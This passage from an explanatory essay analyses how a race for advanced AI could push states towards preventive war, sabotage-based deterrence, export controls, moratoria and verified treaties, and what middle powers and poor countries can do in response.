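Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that economic shifts large and rapid enough to set off a preventive war have been "exceedingly rare". Their rarity is a good reason not to explain most past wars this way, but it is less reassuring about AI, because models of explosive growth predict this kind of shift. If the economists who expect slow change are right, AI will not cause such shifts.

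Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object on theoretical grounds in *The Armed Peace* that the usual account does not show how fighting solves the commitment problem. Powell's condition assumes that a war settles the matter for good. But a country that lost its data centres could rebuild them, and its rival would then have to decide again whether to attack, perhaps with fewer weapons and a more hostile neighbour.

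*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that a state would strike before its rival succeeded. The author puts more weight on the commitment problem, but misjudgement could also be a serious danger. A government might wrongly believe that its rival was about to pull far ahead, because AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them and software is easier to hide than a fleet.

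### Deterrence by sabotage

A nuclear war would destroy far more than a quarter of the value of whatever two great powers disagree about, so under Powell's condition they have no reason to start one over a shift in power. Sabotage would do much less damage. If sabotage put only 2% of that value at risk, preventing a permanent shift of just over two percentage points would justify it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that this threat will create a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If a state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals could disable the project, for instance with a cyberattack. Knowing this, states would not try. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and looking for ways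 to keep it stable, not calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

The proposal's main attraction is that it requires little trust. States already have the means to sabotage data centres and strong reasons to threaten it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising because it could prevent a race, but also lists several weaknesses:

- Sabotage could escalate into open war.
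- It would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it for good.
- Companies could harden their data centres until only missiles could destroy them. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable.

If dominance comes from economic growth, rivals would also struggle to decide how much growth is too much. A secret project to build superintelligence is a definite target, but a country that pulls ahead by installing millions of robots may never do anything that looks like a bid for dominance. Sytsma finds that early intervention works better, which adds to the pressure on followers to act while the evidence is still weak.

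### Leaders: restrict, sell or share

A country ahead in AI has to decide how much of its technology others may use. Restricting access slows copying but reduces sales. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Restrictions also have political drawbacks. Davidson points out that a determined American effort to outgrow everyone else would conflict with many Americans' values, because it would shut out other democracies and make the whole world poorer, including the United States. It could also convince rivals that the United States wanted to dominate them, the belief most likely to provoke sabotage.

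Selling AI abroad brings in money and makes customers dependent on the seller, who can threaten to cut them off. A leading country that cares mostly about its income will want to sell, while one that cares mostly about its rank may give up income to stay further ahead.

Unlike selling AI, sharing it gives other countries some control over it. As a modern version of compensation, a leader could let a rival own part of its AI industry or place some of its data centres on the rival's territory. In the example above, the rising country was much better off limiting its own strength than it would have been in a war. However, a leader that feels safe from attack has little reason to make concessions for peace, and wider control over powerful AI gives more people the chance to misuse it.

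### Rivals: catch up, deter or negotiate

A follower can try to close the gap by building more data centres, copying the leader's methods and adopting AI faster. This requires no agreement with anyone and brings economic gains even if the follower stays slightly behind, but it also gives the leader a reason to move faster.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before it exists. A hurried project is also more likely to lose control of what it builds, in which case no state would benefit.

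A shared fear of losing control could make negotiation attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests if its expected loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence is greater than its expected gain from supremacy. Suppose a country is certain to win the race, values supremacy at 50, and has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI. If losing control would mean a loss of 300, racing brings an expected gain of 40 and an expected loss of 60, so the country should stop even though it would win. If the loss would be only 100, the expected loss is 20 and the country should race.

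The result depends on numbers that governments don't agree on. A government that sees little danger will want to continue even if its rival would prefer to stop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that the evidence may become clear only after relations have broken down or uncontrollable systems exist, so it calls for coordination before there is a consensus. According to the South African newspaper The Citizen, the AI researcher Anné Verhoef thinks a worldwide slowdown would be hard to enforce, because if one country or company slowed down, another would probably speed up.

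Verification is the usual answer to that worry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China lead a coalition of states that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence. Both sit on an executive council, and each can check independently whether the other complies. Such a treaty can work without much trust if each side would discover a violation in time to respond before the balance of power shifted. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but a breakthrough in software could leave very little time to respond.

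### Middle powers: blocs, chokepoints and pooled computing

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no developer of leading AI models but can influence how companies use those models, through its market, regional weight or laws. The draft treaty would admit to its council only those middle powers with significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

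Regulation is the most familiar kind of leverage, but its value is disputed. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, the analyst Anton Leicht thinks that middle powers' laws could never do much to constrain leading developers and that trying to constrain them this way is now counterproductive. He also considers these countries' pursuit of technological sovereignty misguided and warns that it leaves them on a "permanent periphery". On this view, they would do better to make themselves useful to the leading countries.

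Joining a leader's bloc gives a middle power access to the best AI and some protection. The middle power's bargaining position is strongest while the leader still needs allies. The United States currently needs its allies to reach half of world output at market exchange rates, but if AI lifted its own share above one half, it would need them much less. An American promise to share the gains later has the same commitment problem as a rising state's promise to its rival. Allies would therefore be safer if they received any guarantees, such as their own data centres, at the start.

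A few middle powers control a chokepoint in chip production, as the Netherlands does through ASML. Threatening to cut off supply gives them more leverage than actually doing it, because a real cut-off would push customers to build replacements and make the supplier a target for pressure. A country that relies on American troops for its defence also can't easily threaten American industry.

Countries other than the United States and China could also pool their computing power and build a model of their own. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, which leaves 18% for the rest, or a quarter of the American total. If the most advanced labs' effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a project with a quarter as much would trail by about seven months, which is close enough to limit what American companies could charge.

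This calculation is very optimistic because it assumes that all the other countries would join and that American companies would own none of their chips. A smaller pool could still run open-weight models for its members' hospitals and governments. That would protect essential services if a foreign supplier cut them off, even if it did little to narrow the gap in growth.

### Poor countries: access, finance and ownership

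Poor countries have less to bargain with. Cheap access to AI is the easiest thing for others to give them, because a company that already has a model can serve another million users at little cost. But even with access, these countries would still lack power stations and robots.

Finance addresses that shortage more directly, and cheaper loans would shorten the adoption lag. But the loans have to be repaid in foreign currency, and a country that has lost its garment exports to robots may struggle to earn enough of it. Financing power lines and ports is probably safer than financing factories that might soon be obsolete, because nearly every use of AI needs electricity.

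Owning assets abroad would give poor countries part of the gains even if they adopted AI slowly. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, their share of world output falls from 21% to 5%. To keep receiving 21% of world income, they would need income from abroad equal to 16% of world output, about a sixth of what the leading economies would produce. By comparison, rich countries have long given around 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid.

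If capital earned all the income in fully automated economies, owning a sixth of that capital would make up the difference. At four dollars of capital for each dollar of output, such a stake would cost about $68 trillion at today's prices. That is three times what these countries produce in a year, so they could not buy it themselves. They would also have to keep reinvesting to stop their share from shrinking as the leaders' capital grew.

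Some proposals would have an international body share the gains from AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes a plan by Hausenloy and colleagues for an organisation that would oversee a moratorium on AI trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The organisation would also allow the benefits of safe AI systems to spread around the world.

A treaty that promised poor countries a share of future profits would be easy to sign now, when nobody knows how large the profits will be. It would also be easy to abandon later, because poor countries could do little to enforce it. Transferring shares now would be harder to undo.

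### What governments say and do

American leaders mostly describe AI as a contest. President Trump, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States leads China and everyone else. In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a paper on AI and a "great divergence", the historians' term for the gap that opened between the West and the rest of the world during industrialisation.

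*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that if some governments treat AI as a winner-takes-all game, tensions may rise whether or not superintelligence is near. A government can start preparing for a rival's world domination without proof that it will happen.

The IMF is more concerned about the countries that AI bypasses. According to The Citizen, Georgieva said in October 2026 that AI is "rapidly becoming a key driver of countries' relative fortunes". She expects AI investment to exceed what earlier generations spent on railways, electricity networks and telecommunications.

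Her remedy, broader access to the technology, would make most countries richer, but a government that cares mainly about its rank has a reason to resist it. If AI doubled American output and left other countries' output unchanged, the American share would rise from 25% to 40%, although the world would be much poorer than if output doubled everywhere.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Regular talks could make it less likely that either government misjudges how far ahead the other is or mistakes an accident for an attack. They would help less with the commitment problem, because a country can describe its plans honestly today and still change them once it is stronger. To solve that problem, the two governments would need limits that each could verify, or a stake in each other's AI industry that would be hard to take back.
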